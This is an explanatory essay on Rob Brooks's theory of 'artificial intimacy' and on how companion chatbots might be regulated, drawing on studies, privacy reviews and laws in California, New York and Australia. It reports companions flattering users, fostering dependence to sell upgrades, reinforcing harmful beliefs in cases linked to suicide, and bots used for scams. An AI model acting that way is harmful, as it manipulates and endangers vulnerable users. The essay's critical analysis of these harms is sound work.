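# Rob Brooks on regulating AI companions and intimacy technology

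## Who is Rob Brooks, and why does he think machines can build intimacy?

Rob Brooks is an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney. Since 2021 he has written about machines that befriend, flirt with or arouse their users, and about how societies might respond to them. He calls these technologies "artificial intimacy" because they engage the human tendencies to make friends, grow close, fall in love and have sex. The most prominent example today is the AI companion, a chatbot or avatar that someone uses for a continuing friendship or romance. According to Becher's *Love in the Age of AI* (2026), Replika, one of the larger companion apps, has about 40 million users, of whom about 500,000 pay for a subscription. Brooks has discussed regulating such products in a book, opinion articles, interviews and a newsletter, where he makes some recommendations and leaves other questions open. His views on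 regulation are all based on a theory of how people become close.

### Career and publications

Brooks studied animal behaviour before he turned to chatbots. His UNSW profile, *Scientia Professor Robert Clinton Brooks*, lists his subjects as mate choice, sexual conflict and ageing, and describes laboratory work mostly on guppies, field crickets and mice, with some projects on humans. He founded UNSW's Evolution and Ecology Research Centre and directed it from 2007 to 2019, according to the podcast Better Thinking. His first book, *Sex, Genes & Rock 'n' Roll* (2011), applied evolutionary thinking to modern life.

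His research on humans has since moved towards technology. UNSW's *Select Publications* includes a 2022 study that linked the online activity of "incels" (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate) to local mating conditions, a 2024 study of the jealousy people expect to feel about a partner's sexual technology, and a 2025 philosophy paper on whether smartphones are parts of our minds or parasites.

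Brooks's *Artificial Intimacy* (2021) brought the two interests together for general readers. He also writes for The Conversation, a site that publishes academics' articles for the public, and runs a newsletter, *Natural History of the Future*, which has included a digest called "Artificial Intimacy News" since March 2025. By July 2026 the digest had reached *Artificial Intimacy News #19*, in which Brooks reminded readers that he did not coin the term "artificial intimacy". He was also hurrying to finish a new book "before it is all redundant".

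### Three types of artificial intimacy

In *Sex bots, virtual friends, VR lovers*, Brooks (2021) sorted the technology into three types. A virtual friend is software that a user relates to socially. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is his everyday example, and he also includes therapy apps and girlfriend chatbots. A digital lover provides sexual or romantic stimulation, as virtual-reality pornography does. An algorithmic matchmaker pairs people with dates, friends or content. Tinder is one, and social media platforms also count because their software determines whose posts each user sees.

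Brooks thinks sex robots, which get most of the public attention, are a distraction. In *What virtual reality and artificial intelligence will mean for sex* (2021), an opinion article for the Los Angeles Times, he predicted that they would stay a niche product because an owner needs "a big closet or a bulletproof ego". He expected more from virtual reality combined with devices that simulate touch. He also states his preference most plainly in this article, where he sides, on balance, "with the machines and against the puritans" because he thinks the technology could make sexuality more relaxed and humane.

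The types have always overlapped. Brooks expected social media to turn from matchmaker into virtual friend, with software that posts and chats as a person would, and he expected virtual friends and digital lovers to merge. A companion app that sells erotic roleplay is already both a virtual friend and a digital lover, which matters to anyone drafting a law that covers only one of them.

### How the mechanism works

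For as long as humans have had speech, anything that talked was another human, probably one "with interests of its own", as Brooks told Becher. Brooks argues that people therefore never evolved a separate way of dealing with talking machines. They use the habits they have for dealing with each other, and a machine that converses gets what he calls a free pass into that part of human psychology. Becher traces the underlying observation to the communication researcher Clifford Nass, who reported in 1994 that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the computer feels nothing. Brooks likewise wrote, in an article republished as Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, that a virtual friend has no feelings but users treat it as though it had.

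Brooks borrows his definition of intimacy from the psychologists Arthur and Elaine Aron: a person becomes intimate with another by taking that other into their own sense of self. The idea is part of self-expansion theory. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a 2025 review, explains that the theory treats growth as a basic human motive. Close relationships help people grow in two ways. Each partner absorbs some of the other's qualities, interests and abilities, and each gets a safe place to try out new sides of themselves. A chatbot seems better suited to providing the safe place. The review cites an experiment in which students who talked to Replika worried less about the impression they were making than students who talked to a human, face to face or online. It is much less clear whether a chatbot has qualities of its own for a user to absorb.

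People reach this state through escalating self-disclosure, in which they exchange increasingly personal information. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot users, scores messages for disclosure, from low for those that merely mention the user to high for those with sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content. As a friendship grows, both sides move up this scale, matching each other's disclosures.

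If closeness follows from a procedure, a machine can carry out that procedure. Brooks calls such routines of social life "human algorithms". In 2021 he argued that nobody would need to teach a virtual friend the Arons' work, because machine learning could find the questions that draw people out from enough data on online conversations.

### The evidence for disclosure

The Arons tested the procedure on strangers, pairing them at random and giving them questions to ask and answer in turn. Some pairs got a set of 36 questions that began with harmless topics, such as the ideal dinner guest, and progressed to what they would most regret leaving unsaid if they died that evening. Other pairs got only small talk. According to Brooks, the pairs with the personal questions grew much closer than the small-talk pairs and stayed closer for many weeks. One couple, he says, married and invited the Arons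 to the wedding. The marriage proves little, but the random assignment matters because it rules out the possibility that people who already liked each other chose to say more.

More recent research with humans is consistent with this. In *Gender-specific interpersonal neural synchronization during same-gender closeness-building interactions among strangers*, a 2026 study with 124 participants, strangers made small talk and then went through three sets of increasingly personal questions. Their closeness rose from each stage to the next, except between the first and second sets of questions. But because the stages came in a fixed order, participants had also spent more time together by the later ones, which may account for some of the rise.

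Brooks cites research in which people found computers more likeable and trustworthy when programmers had made them "disclose" weaknesses, such as by announcing that they were running slowly because some scripts needed debugging. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) reviews several similar studies, including one in which Moon found that people develop intimacy with computers through reciprocal disclosure. In another, Ho and colleagues found that emotional disclosures had stronger effects than factual ones, especially on how warm the partner seemed. However, *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) calls the findings on machine disclosure mixed and cites a case in which a chatbot's deep, reciprocal disclosures failed to produce intimacy.

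The closest test of Brooks's mechanism is a German study, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), which ran a 15-minute text version of the Arons' procedure with 492 university students. Each student answered eight questions, either small talk or deep, and read a partner's reply after each answer. Real students had written some of the replies in advance. Google's PaLM 2, a language model already dated when the paper appeared, had written the others in the voice of invented students. Participants then rated their closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost fully overlapping.

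When the researchers presented every partner as human, participants in deep conversations felt closer to their partner if the replies came from an AI (4.48) than if they came from a human (3.85). The AI's replies also contained more self-disclosure, measured by counting words about the self, emotions and social life, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI. Those participants felt less close on average (3.72 against 4.17), but their closeness still grew over the conversation.

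These results support Brooks's main point but complicate the details. An ordinary language model given a one-sentence instruction produced more self-disclosure than real people did, so it already had the skill he thought machines would pick up from data, without special training. But deep questions did not create more closeness than small talk overall, as they had in the Arons' study, and small talk had the higher average when the replies were written by humans. The partner's openness predicted how close participants felt to the partner, though it explained only about 6 percent of the variation, and participants' own openness did not predict closeness. The experiment was also more limited than talking to a commercial companion. The replies were fixed in advance, so no partner could respond to what a participant had just written, and there was no second conversation.

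Brooks's 2024 lecture slides, which share the title *Artificial Intimacy* with the book, present a study by Megan Eng, Sylvia Harmon-Jones and Brooks that was then "in prep". It compared deep with minimal self-disclosure in conversations with a chatbot and measured closeness with the same overlapping circles. A diagram shows positive links between the type of conversation, the information each side gave, the depth of the disclosure and the final closeness. The direct effect of conversation type on closeness was not significant. That pattern would fit the theory well, since it suggests that deep conversations work through what the two sides exchange. But the slide gives no sample size or effect sizes, and the study is not among UNSW's listed publications, which run to 2025. Until a full version is out, the study is a sign of what Brooks expects and adds little to the evidence.

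### Time taken from other people

Closeness to a machine may do harm if it takes time from a person's other relationships, and Brooks suspects that it does. He argues that monkeys and apes build alliances by grooming each other, and that humans do it mostly by gossiping. The time for this is limited. By the figures he gave in 2021, humans spent about 192 minutes a day on gossip and other social "grooming" before smartphones. The average social media user now spends 153 minutes a day on social media. Brooks concludes that social media takes time from offline relationships, play and sleep.

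The comparison is weak evidence. The 192 minutes describe people in general and the 153 minutes describe social media users, so the comparison doesn't track changes in the same individuals. Nothing shows that the 153 minutes came out of the 192, so we can't conclude that users have only 39 minutes left for everyone else. Brooks himself says that some of the 153 minutes came out of sleep. Part of the time on social media also goes to messaging friends, which is grooming by his definition. Both figures also predate the spread of AI companions, and Brooks extends the argument to them by analogy. In *Artificial Intimacy News #18*, in May 2026, he counted himself among those who expect conversational technologies to behave "like social media on steroids".

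Better evidence has started to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users at two points in time and found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with humans and, through that, lower well-being. This closely matches Brooks's displacement argument. But people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to chatbots for that reason, and a two-wave survey cannot fully rule this out. The study's measure of intensity also averages daily time with the number of chatbots a person uses and how attached they feel, so a high score does not necessarily mean many hours of use.

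SmarterArticles' blog post *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in Nature Human Behaviour led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford. The users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest well-being, especially those with few people to talk to. Perhaps confiding in a machine harms them, or perhaps unhappy people have more to confide. The Arons' procedure was meant only to create closeness, and disclosure can make a user feel close to a chatbot without improving the user's life.

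Brooks wrote in July 2026 that it is "an open empirical question" whether people lose their skills at intimacy when machines do the work, and that answering it needs better-designed research. He has also held since 2021 that an artificial substitute could be far better than nothing for people who cannot find human company or cannot afford care; the concern that machines will displace human relationships has little force for people who lack such relationships.

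### From real feelings to real injuries

In February 2023, after changes to the Replika app had left many users grieving, Brooks wrote in *I tried the Replika AI companion*, published in The Conversation, that the episode showed feelings for virtual friends can prove "overwhelmingly real". If the technology can cause such pain, he wrote, perhaps people should stop viewing it as trivial. He linked the changes to a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, which had threatened the app with a fine, but he called only for people to pay attention and did not propose a law.

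Brooks's account still leads easily to regulation. A lawmaker who accepts it does not have to decide whether a chatbot can love anyone, because what matters is the user's attachment and loss. A company also controls the process that produces the attachment. It decides what its companion asks, how much the companion appears to confide, what to charge for and whether to keep the service running. If one of those decisions harms a user, there is a business to hold responsible, even though the companion is not a person.

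## What does Brooks want from the companies that sell intimacy technology?

In April 2021, when Brooks's book appeared, UNSW's *Virtual sex and dollbots could lead to exploitation, academic warns* paraphrased his view that societies will be safer and more pleasant if social media companies do not get monopoly control over data, intimacy technologies are regulated, and nobody cracks down on their sexual nature. Brooks himself said the aim is to "make sure that people are safe", with consent where it is required, while keeping a relaxed attitude towards sex.

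These conditions fall well short of a plan. Brooks did not define a data monopoly, name a regulator or say whether the remedy is to break companies up, limit what they collect or let users take their data elsewhere. The condition about data mentions only social media companies, which he classes as algorithmic matchmakers. He did not extend it to companion apps, though doing so seems fair because he expected social media to turn into virtual friends.

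### Blackmail, scams and persuasion

Most of the harms Brooks had in mind begin with personal data. He told UNSW that people in simulated relationships would want privacy "because the capacity for blackmail is high", and that the capacity for manipulation is high too. Someone who has spent months confiding in a chatbot has produced a written record of their desires, grievances and weak points, and Brooks objects that users do not own that record.

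Brooks described scams in which a bot builds a relationship with someone and then passes what it has learned to a human scammer, and others in which the bot runs the whole fraud. He also worried about people who already manipulate, harass or coerce others, because a tool that helps people form healthy relationships can also help someone corrupt those relationships.

Persuasion is the harm that involves ordinary business, such as selling advertising. Brooks said that software that can match a user with a partner can also match them with whatever "paying advertisers and political candidates want". He imagined bots telling each voter what they want to hear, which he thought could be a huge challenge to democracy.

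His condition about monopoly works best against persuasion. A company that holds most people's data can sell influence over most people, and dividing the data among companies would weaken that influence. But a blackmailer needs only one leak, so many small companion companies, each storing users' confessions and each with its own security flaws, might expose users to more blackmail than a monopoly would. Preventing that requires security standards and limits on how long companies keep conversations. Brooks's condition about regulation could cover these measures, but he did not specify them.

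### The case for subscriptions

Brooks prefers a business model in which users pay. In 2021 he tried Replika and named his companion Hope. He told Los Angeles Times readers that Hope asked how he was feeling, gave sensible replies and seemed intent on flirting with him. To go further, Hope asked him for US$70 a year.

Brooks still called subscription the best model available, because a paying user can expect privacy. A company that depends on advertising earns more when it knows more about its users and keeps them online longer. A subscription company earns its money by selling a product, so it could leave the data alone. Brooks did not ask governments to make subscriptions compulsory.

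Raffaele Ciriello, a University of Sydney researcher who interviews and surveys companion users, is less impressed by this model. Replika and its competitors are "freemium" products, with a free basic app and paid extras such as the romantic partner option. Companies that make money this way "have all the incentives to get users hooked and dependent", he told Phiddian (2025) for *AI companion apps such as Replika need more effective safety controls*, an article for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC.

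Hope's sales pitch illustrates the objection. The free conversation builds closeness through escalating self-disclosure, and the company asks for money once the user has some reason to want more. The user then pays because of an attachment that the company's product created, whereas an advertiser pays for the user's attention.

The strength of the incentive depends on how users pay. With a flat fee of US$70 a year, the company earns nothing extra from a subscriber who talks to Hope for six hours a day instead of one, although a more attached subscriber is less likely to cancel. With in-app purchases, there is no limit on what a user can spend. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026), a law article on advertising in companion apps, mentions a widely reported case in which a woman learned that her husband had spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. Brooks's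 argument for subscriptions is therefore more convincing for apps that charge a flat fee than for apps that sell in-app purchases.

An incentive to create dependence does not mean that users become dependent. Bethanie Drake-Maples, a Stanford researcher, and her colleagues studied more than 1,000 students who used Replika. Phiddian reports that significantly more of them said the app stimulated their human relationships than said it displaced them, and that 30 said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. But the participants chose to take part and were much lonelier than the general population, so their experience may not be typical. Drake-Maples also said there is "absolutely money to be made by isolating people". She wants rules requiring companies to program companions to encourage contact with other humans. Such rules would apply however a company was paid, so they would address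 Ciriello's concern more directly than a change of business model.

### Does paying buy privacy?

Brooks's argument also assumes that companies will protect the data of users who pay them. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation's consumer review *Replika* (7 February 2024) found that the Replika app treated conversations very differently from other data.

The company's privacy policy on conversations came close to what Brooks hoped for. In it, the company promised not to use the content of chats, or sensitive details such as a user's health or sexual orientation, for marketing or advertising. But the policy also allowed the company to use chats for "developing [their] business and marketing strategies", and Mozilla could not tell how much of this material went into training the company's AI models.

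The company made no similar promise about behavioural data. Its policy allowed it to share the links people clicked, the pages they visited and their advertising IDs with advertising companies, and it conceded that this might legally count as a sale. Mozilla's testers counted 210 trackers within five minutes of use, some of which sent data to Facebook. The passages Mozilla quotes make no exception for subscribers. Paying users could expect the company to keep the text of their conversations from advertisers, but perhaps not the fact that they used a companion app.

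Security was poor as well. The testers opened an account with the password "11111111". Users could not delete individual messages without deleting the whole account, and Mozilla was not sure that even this would erase everything. Replika also said it could not offer end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented the company from reading messages, because its servers needed the plain text to train each user's companion. Any company whose companion learns from users on its servers has to hold a readable copy of their conversations, so the risk of blackmail remains even when users pay for a subscription.

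Mozilla had first reviewed Replika about a year earlier and called it the worst app it had ever reviewed. By February 2024 Replika had begun asking users whether they were over 18 and had added a section on data deletion to its policy, but Mozilla said the app had "not really" improved. The 2024 review shows that a company with paying subscribers can still share data with advertisers, but Replika's practices may have changed since then.

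### Advertising inside the conversation

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, in the free version and in Go, a low-cost subscription, but not in the Pro, Business and Enterprise versions (Backholer and Ciriello, 2026, *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT*). This partly supports Brooks's view of subscriptions, since some customers can pay to avoid advertising. But Go subscribers pay and see advertisements anyway, so a subscription protects users only if the company also commits not to advertise to them.

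Kathryn Backholer, of Deakin University, and Ciriello also wrote about the plan in the medical journal The Lancet, under a title that began "Public health warning". In a passage Brooks quoted in his newsletter in spring 2026, they called the move predictable, given how much money AI models lose and how profitable targeted advertising has been on digital platforms, and described OpenAI's safeguards as voluntary. Brooks made his comparison with "social media on steroids" in the same newsletter. He expected equally devastating consequences but did not propose a rule to prevent them.

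Backholer and Ciriello did propose rules in their article for The Conversation. They suggested that Australian regulators could require transparency, ban political advertising and advertising that harms health, and punish serious breaches with penalties that include shutting down a service. They also wanted Australia to build its own AI tools. Their reasoning about social media is close to Brooks's. They argue that advertising gradually changed what companies had reason to build, until the companies harmed the public as a by-product of making a profit.

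The people most exposed may be those who weren't looking for a companion. In *Advertising to the distressed*, an April 2026 article on the BMJ's blog site, Gross and van Kolfschooten write that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. About 10 percent of them used it for emotional support, and more than a million talked to it about problems such as depression, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. An advertiser who could reach those people during such a conversation would know far more about their state of mind than advertisers can usually learn from a search engine.

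Figueroa argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotional content in emotional or relational exchanges, including in apps that users pay for. People speak differently to a friend than to a salesperson, and putting a recommendation in a companion's comforting message exploits the trust people give to friends. Any single sale might look trivial, but Figueroa thinks the effects become transformative across millions of conversations. This rule addresses commercial persuasion more directly than Brooks's preference for subscriptions, because it limits what the bot may say regardless of who pays. It might not have stopped Hope, who openly asked for money. A stricter version could require companies to make such offers outside the chat, on an ordinary payment screen.

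### A charge for training data

In a June 2025 newsletter essay, Brooks also asked whether it is time to charge companies for AI training data and build a global wealth fund. The essay's title describes companies as "mining the history of human creativity and experience". In the subtitle, Brooks urges societies to act on the lessons of fossil fuels and avoid the mistakes they made during the rise of social media, cigarettes and alcohol.

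The comparison with fossil fuels suggests a fund like Norway's, which invests the state's oil revenue on behalf of the public. A data fund would treat the written and recorded past as a similar common resource, for which AI companies would pay. The comparison with cigarettes, alcohol and social media is about timing. Each became a large, profitable and influential industry before governments dealt seriously with its harms.

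Much depends on who would receive the money. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026) describes a scheme from the organisation Good Ancestors that combines a permit for AI training with a fund for creators. Australia's prime minister said in a July 2026 speech that writers, journalists and artists must keep ownership of their work. One expert in the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's AI in Australia's interests address* (2026) noted that the speech left open the possibility of a reparations fund for work that AI companies had already taken.

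*How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the campaign group Equal Right, is closer to the global fund in Brooks's title. It proposes an international fund, modelled on existing sovereign wealth funds, that would pay everyone a dividend. The choice between the two approaches matters for intimacy technology. If companions learned to draw people out by studying vast numbers of ordinary conversations, as Brooks predicted in 2021, most of the people they learned from were not professional creators, and a fund for writers and artists would pay them nothing.

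Charging for data would not make it private, however, because a company could pay the fee and still train its models on users' confessions. A government that earned income from the fee might also become reluctant to limit data collection, as governments that depend on oil revenue can be slow to restrict drilling. A wealth fund could share the profits of artificial intimacy more widely, but the harms Brooks listed in 2021 would still need separate rules.

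### Against sexual prohibition

In his Los Angeles Times article, Brooks sided with the machines "against the puritans" and predicted that artificial intimacy would become the next front in the culture wars, as the pill, abortion and internet pornography had before it. He expected opposition from the religious right and the anti-pornography left, and some unease from the wider public. He acknowledged but did not answer one of the critics' concerns, that treating objects like humans might lead people to treat some humans like objects.

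He had made a more specific complaint earlier that year, telling UNSW that laws were "cropping up" that restricted sexual content online and made content providers responsible for it. He thought their real target was sex work. He named no statute and may have had others in mind, but his description fits FOSTA, a 2018 United States law that exposed websites to liability for promoting or facilitating prostitution. Laws of that kind regulate platforms and the people who sell sex through them, so Brooks's objection to them does not settle the case against banning erotic chatbots.

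Brooks defends digital lovers partly because they might prevent harm. He argues that dating apps direct attention towards the most attractive users, especially among men, and leave many others with almost none. This contributes to what he called "a surplus of young, unpartnered men prone to violence". Digital lovers could relieve some of these men's frustration. He told UNSW that better sex robots might make people's search for what they think they want less urgent, less frantic and "hopefully a little bit less violent".

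Little evidence supports the last step. Cox-George and Bewley reviewed the literature to see whether it supported claims that sex robots reduce violence and sex crimes. A criminologist discussing their review for SBS concluded that "we need more evidence", and argued that the robots could instead empower some people who offend against women and children. The computer scientist Kate Devlin, who is broadly sympathetic to the technology, told Interview Magazine in *Will Sex Robots Cure The ‘Incel’ Phenomenon?* that she definitely did not think robots would solve the problem of incels.

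Opponents of the technology lack evidence too. An article in The Conversation (2019) argued that sex robots, as then programmed, devalued consent and encouraged the "pornification" of women. But at a UNSW Centre for Ideas talk that Brooks chaired, Devlin said she had never found evidence that sex robots lead to real-world violence against women. Both sides also argue mainly about robots, which Brooks expects to remain a niche product. Findings about robots may have little bearing on erotic chatbots, which cost far less and reach far more people.

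Brooks can oppose a ban without the claim about violence. He can argue that adults should be free to use these products unless someone shows that they cause harm, and nobody has yet shown that they make users violent. That argument is weaker for the harms he identified himself, such as manipulation and lost privacy, which he wants regulation to address. Governments could impose strict consumer rules on an erotic companion that pressures a lonely user to spend more, without any law against its sexual content.

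In *Book Review*, Natalia Kucirkova (2021), a professor who studies children's media and digital personalisation, doubted that Brooks had thought such questions through in his book. She praised its history of how technology has changed sexual practices, but thought his biological approach risked reducing intimacy to physical pleasure, with too little on trust, empathy and belonging. She also thought he underestimated how long people would take to welcome intimacy technology into their lives.

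Brooks was closer to the truth about the pace of adoption, since tens of millions of people have since tried companion apps. The charge that he reduces intimacy to pleasure is only partly fair, because Kucirkova herself quotes him saying that friendship and love grow from mutual attention, generosity and self-disclosure. Her criticism of how he handles ethics is harder to answer. She wrote that a book on this subject should not give only "cursory attention" to moral and social questions, such as the effects of artificial intimacy on sexual inequality and toxic masculinity. Brooks does discuss sexual inequality, but mostly as a source of frustration that technology might relieve. He says much less about what men might learn from a partner that a company has designed to please them, or about whether a user who has grown attached to a bot can freely consent to what it sells.

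## How far do disclosure and age limits meet the harms Brooks describes?

Lawmakers have mostly responded to AI companions with machine disclosure rules, which require a chatbot to tell users they are dealing with a machine, and age limits, which keep children away from certain products or content. Age limits depend on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, from self-declaration to identity checks. Brooks proposes no specific rule of either kind in his 2021 article on artificial intimacy or his 2026 interview with Becher, but his theory of how machines build intimacy gives some idea of how well each would work.

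### What a label changes

Disclosure works best against deception. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a human suitor will probably reconsider once a notice corrects the mistake, although scammers are unlikely to obey a labelling law.

Most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software. Brooks knew this about Hope, the Replika companion he tried in 2021, and he still noticed it flirting with him. Hardly anyone mistakes Alexa for a person, yet Brooks wrote that year that people already talked to Siri and Alexa to feel less lonely. In his account, people respond to the conversation itself. A disclosure label changes what users believe about their companion, but their attachment may not depend on that belief.

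Attachment also takes time to form. "The sociopath in your pocket", a June 2025 essay in Brooks's newsletter, opens with Bel, who slowly becomes less wary as she talks with Cy, apparently a chatbot, and falls in love with him. A notice at the start of the first chat would reach someone like Bel while she was still wary and needed it least. New York's 2025 companion law partly addresses this by requiring a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

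In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) doubt that even repeated notices will do much on their own. They trace disclosure rules to the "Eliza effect", Joseph Weizenbaum's name for people's social reactions to the rudimentary chatbot he built in the 1960s. The rules are meant to keep users from getting too attached by reminding them that a chatbot isn't human. But people can respond emotionally during a conversation and judge it more coolly before or afterwards, and some deliberately let themselves treat the chatbot as human because the experience is richer that way. Fraser and colleagues still support notices, which cost little and may help some users.

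The German experiment described earlier fits this view, because students who knew their partner was an AI felt less close to it but still grew closer as they talked. But one short conversation cannot show whether the difference would shrink or widen over months of use.

Disclosing that a companion is a program could even strengthen users' trust in it. In research Brooks cites, people trusted computers more after reading messages admitting faults. These could be faults that only a machine has, in which case the message also revealed that the speaker was a machine. An affectionate message in which a companion says it is only a program might therefore satisfy a disclosure law while deepening the user's attachment. The evidence on self-disclosure by machines is mixed, so the effect may be small. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring a fixed, impersonal notice outside the companion's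 messages.

Other effects of companions have little to do with deception. Brooks told Becher that flattery from chatbots might lead everyone to overestimate their own attractiveness. Compliments may have this effect even on someone who knows they come from a machine.

### Lonely adults and teenagers

Age limits assume that companions affect children and adults differently, and Brooks's views give this some support. He argues that virtual friends can be better than nothing for people who lack other company or care. In 2021 he pointed to unmet demand for mental health support and to therapy bots that were already taking patients through cognitive behaviour therapy. In the same article he warned that the effects of time on social media on mental health "may be profound, especially for teens and young adults", but he offered no separate evidence about teenagers and chatbots.

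The best-known evidence for the benefits is the Stanford study of Replika users, which Becher dates to 2023. Thirty participants, about 3 percent of the sample, said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. According to the newsletter After Babel, the study covered 1,006 adults, mostly college students, of whom 90 percent described their companion as human-like and 81 percent called it an "intelligence". These answers fit Brooks's theory, because people who call something human-like usually know that it isn't human. But the participants were volunteers using much weaker software than today's. The study shows that some users feel a companion has helped them greatly, but not how often that happens among users in general.

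Longitudinal studies are less encouraging. Becher mentions one from 2025 that linked frequent daily use to greater emotional dependence and less social engagement in real life. Its findings match those of the two-wave survey discussed earlier, but both leave unclear whether chatbot use causes isolation or results from it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a companion or go without one, then follow them for months.

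Fraser and colleagues warn against treating all users as lonely or unwell. They conclude from the research they review that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense engagement, and that companions often complement human relationships. They also take the worst cases seriously, including the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III after a sustained romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. They call such deaths "sentinel events", which show how serious harm could plausibly happen but do not establish that chatbots generally cause suicide. The conversations in these cases were emotionally intense and often reinforced the user's harmful beliefs, and nothing effectively interrupted them or brought in human help.

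This evidence supports extra protection for children, who are still learning how to have relationships, but it doesn't justify treating everyone over 18 as safe. Fraser and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on a person's situation as well as their age, so a recently bereaved adult might be at more risk than a contented 17-year-old, and an age limit can't account for that.

### California's law

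California's SB 243, also from 2025, combines disclosure with a few protections for minors. Under the law, as Fraser and colleagues describe it, a company must tell adults that they are talking to a machine only if a reasonable person might be misled. For children, the law requires notices similar to New York's. The company must also:

- detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services;
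- take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for minors;
- publish its suicide protocol, and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including on how many crisis referrals it has made.

Victims can sue for damages.

The rule for adults deals only with deception, so an adult who pays for a Replika girlfriend and knows she is an AI may never be entitled to a notice. The suicide protocol is more useful to such a user because it responds to signs of danger whatever the user believes. But it is meant for emergencies, and someone who is slowly losing touch with friends may never trigger it.

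California's law also excludes some of the technology that worries Brooks. It exempts standalone voice-activated devices and most video game characters. Brooks counted both as virtual friends and called assistants such as Alexa the most common kind by far. The law probably covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it exempts systems "used only for" purposes such as productivity, and ChatGPT clearly has other uses. New York's 2025 law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so it is less clear whether that law covers ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues want lawmakers to include general-purpose chatbots because many of the most serious reported cases involved them.

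New York's legislature has since gone further, passing a bill in June that prohibits companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans repeat measures that did not work for social media and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But if transparency means little more than labels, Brooks's theory gives little reason to think it would protect a teenager who already knows that the companion is software.

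### Australia's codes

Australia began by regulating what chatbots can produce. Its Age-Restricted Material Codes, which were in force by March 2026, cover chatbots, pornography sites and other services. Industry drafted the codes, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, enforces them. Under the code that Fraser and colleagues examined, a company first assesses the risk that its system will generate pornography, self-harm material or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the company must use age assurance, control access and monitor whether these measures work. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age assurance and safeguards that prevent the material. Companion services must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that breaches a direction to comply may face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

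In March 2026 eSafety published *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It describes the companies' practices between July and September 2025, before the codes, so it doesn't show whether the codes work. None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings or on the age users gave at signup. Only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. eSafety found that Nomi gave users who repeatedly requested child sexual abuse material a seven-day suspension.

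The companies changed quickly after the regulator, eSafety, began questioning them. Character.AI introduced age assurance in Australia and removed open-ended chat for under-18s. Nomi promised further age checks, Chai began charging for its companions, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. eSafety considers these changes positive, and for children they probably are. But Chub AI's withdrawal also shut out adults. Chai's charge may keep out many children who have no bank card, but it also keeps out adults who cannot afford it, and Brooks's case for virtual friends rests partly on the needs of people who cannot afford care.

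Stricter checks on companion apps would still miss most of the children who confide in chatbots. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, only 8 percent had ever used an AI companion, while 78 percent had used an AI assistant, according to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*. Of the children who had used either, 22 percent had chatted with one about feelings or challenges in their lives, which is about 17 percent of all the children surveyed and roughly twice the share who had ever used a companion. By contrast, After Babel cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of US teenagers said they had used an AI companion. The gap is so large that the two surveys probably define companions differently. A law that applies only to products sold as companions would also face the difficulty of defining them.

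### A ban on simulated intimacy with children

The Australian codes will soon give way to a broader law. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Act takes effect in a year and will require companies to find and reduce foreseeable risks before people get hurt. The maximum fine is A$109 million or 5 percent of global revenue. Users will be able to sue, and an external complaints body will give them a faster alternative to court. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

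Unlike the codes, the Act deals with intimacy directly. In June the government was still rejecting a blanket ban on teenagers using chatbots, and the communications minister said existing laws already protected them, as Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia’s under 16 social media ban* (2026) recounts. In October the government accepted an amendment from Chaney, an independent MP. At that stage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), the amendment applied to chatbot material or conduct that both simulates emotional intimacy and encourages a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships". It did not stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes.

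This is close to Brooks's worry that artificial intimacy takes time from other people. It could be hard to enforce if a regulator had to show that a particular child had replaced friends with a chatbot, since researchers struggle to show such displacement even with large samples. A regulator could more easily examine the product. If a companion begs a child not to log off, or discourages the child from seeing friends, the company is encouraging dependence whether or not that child becomes dependent.

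### The company's power over the relationship

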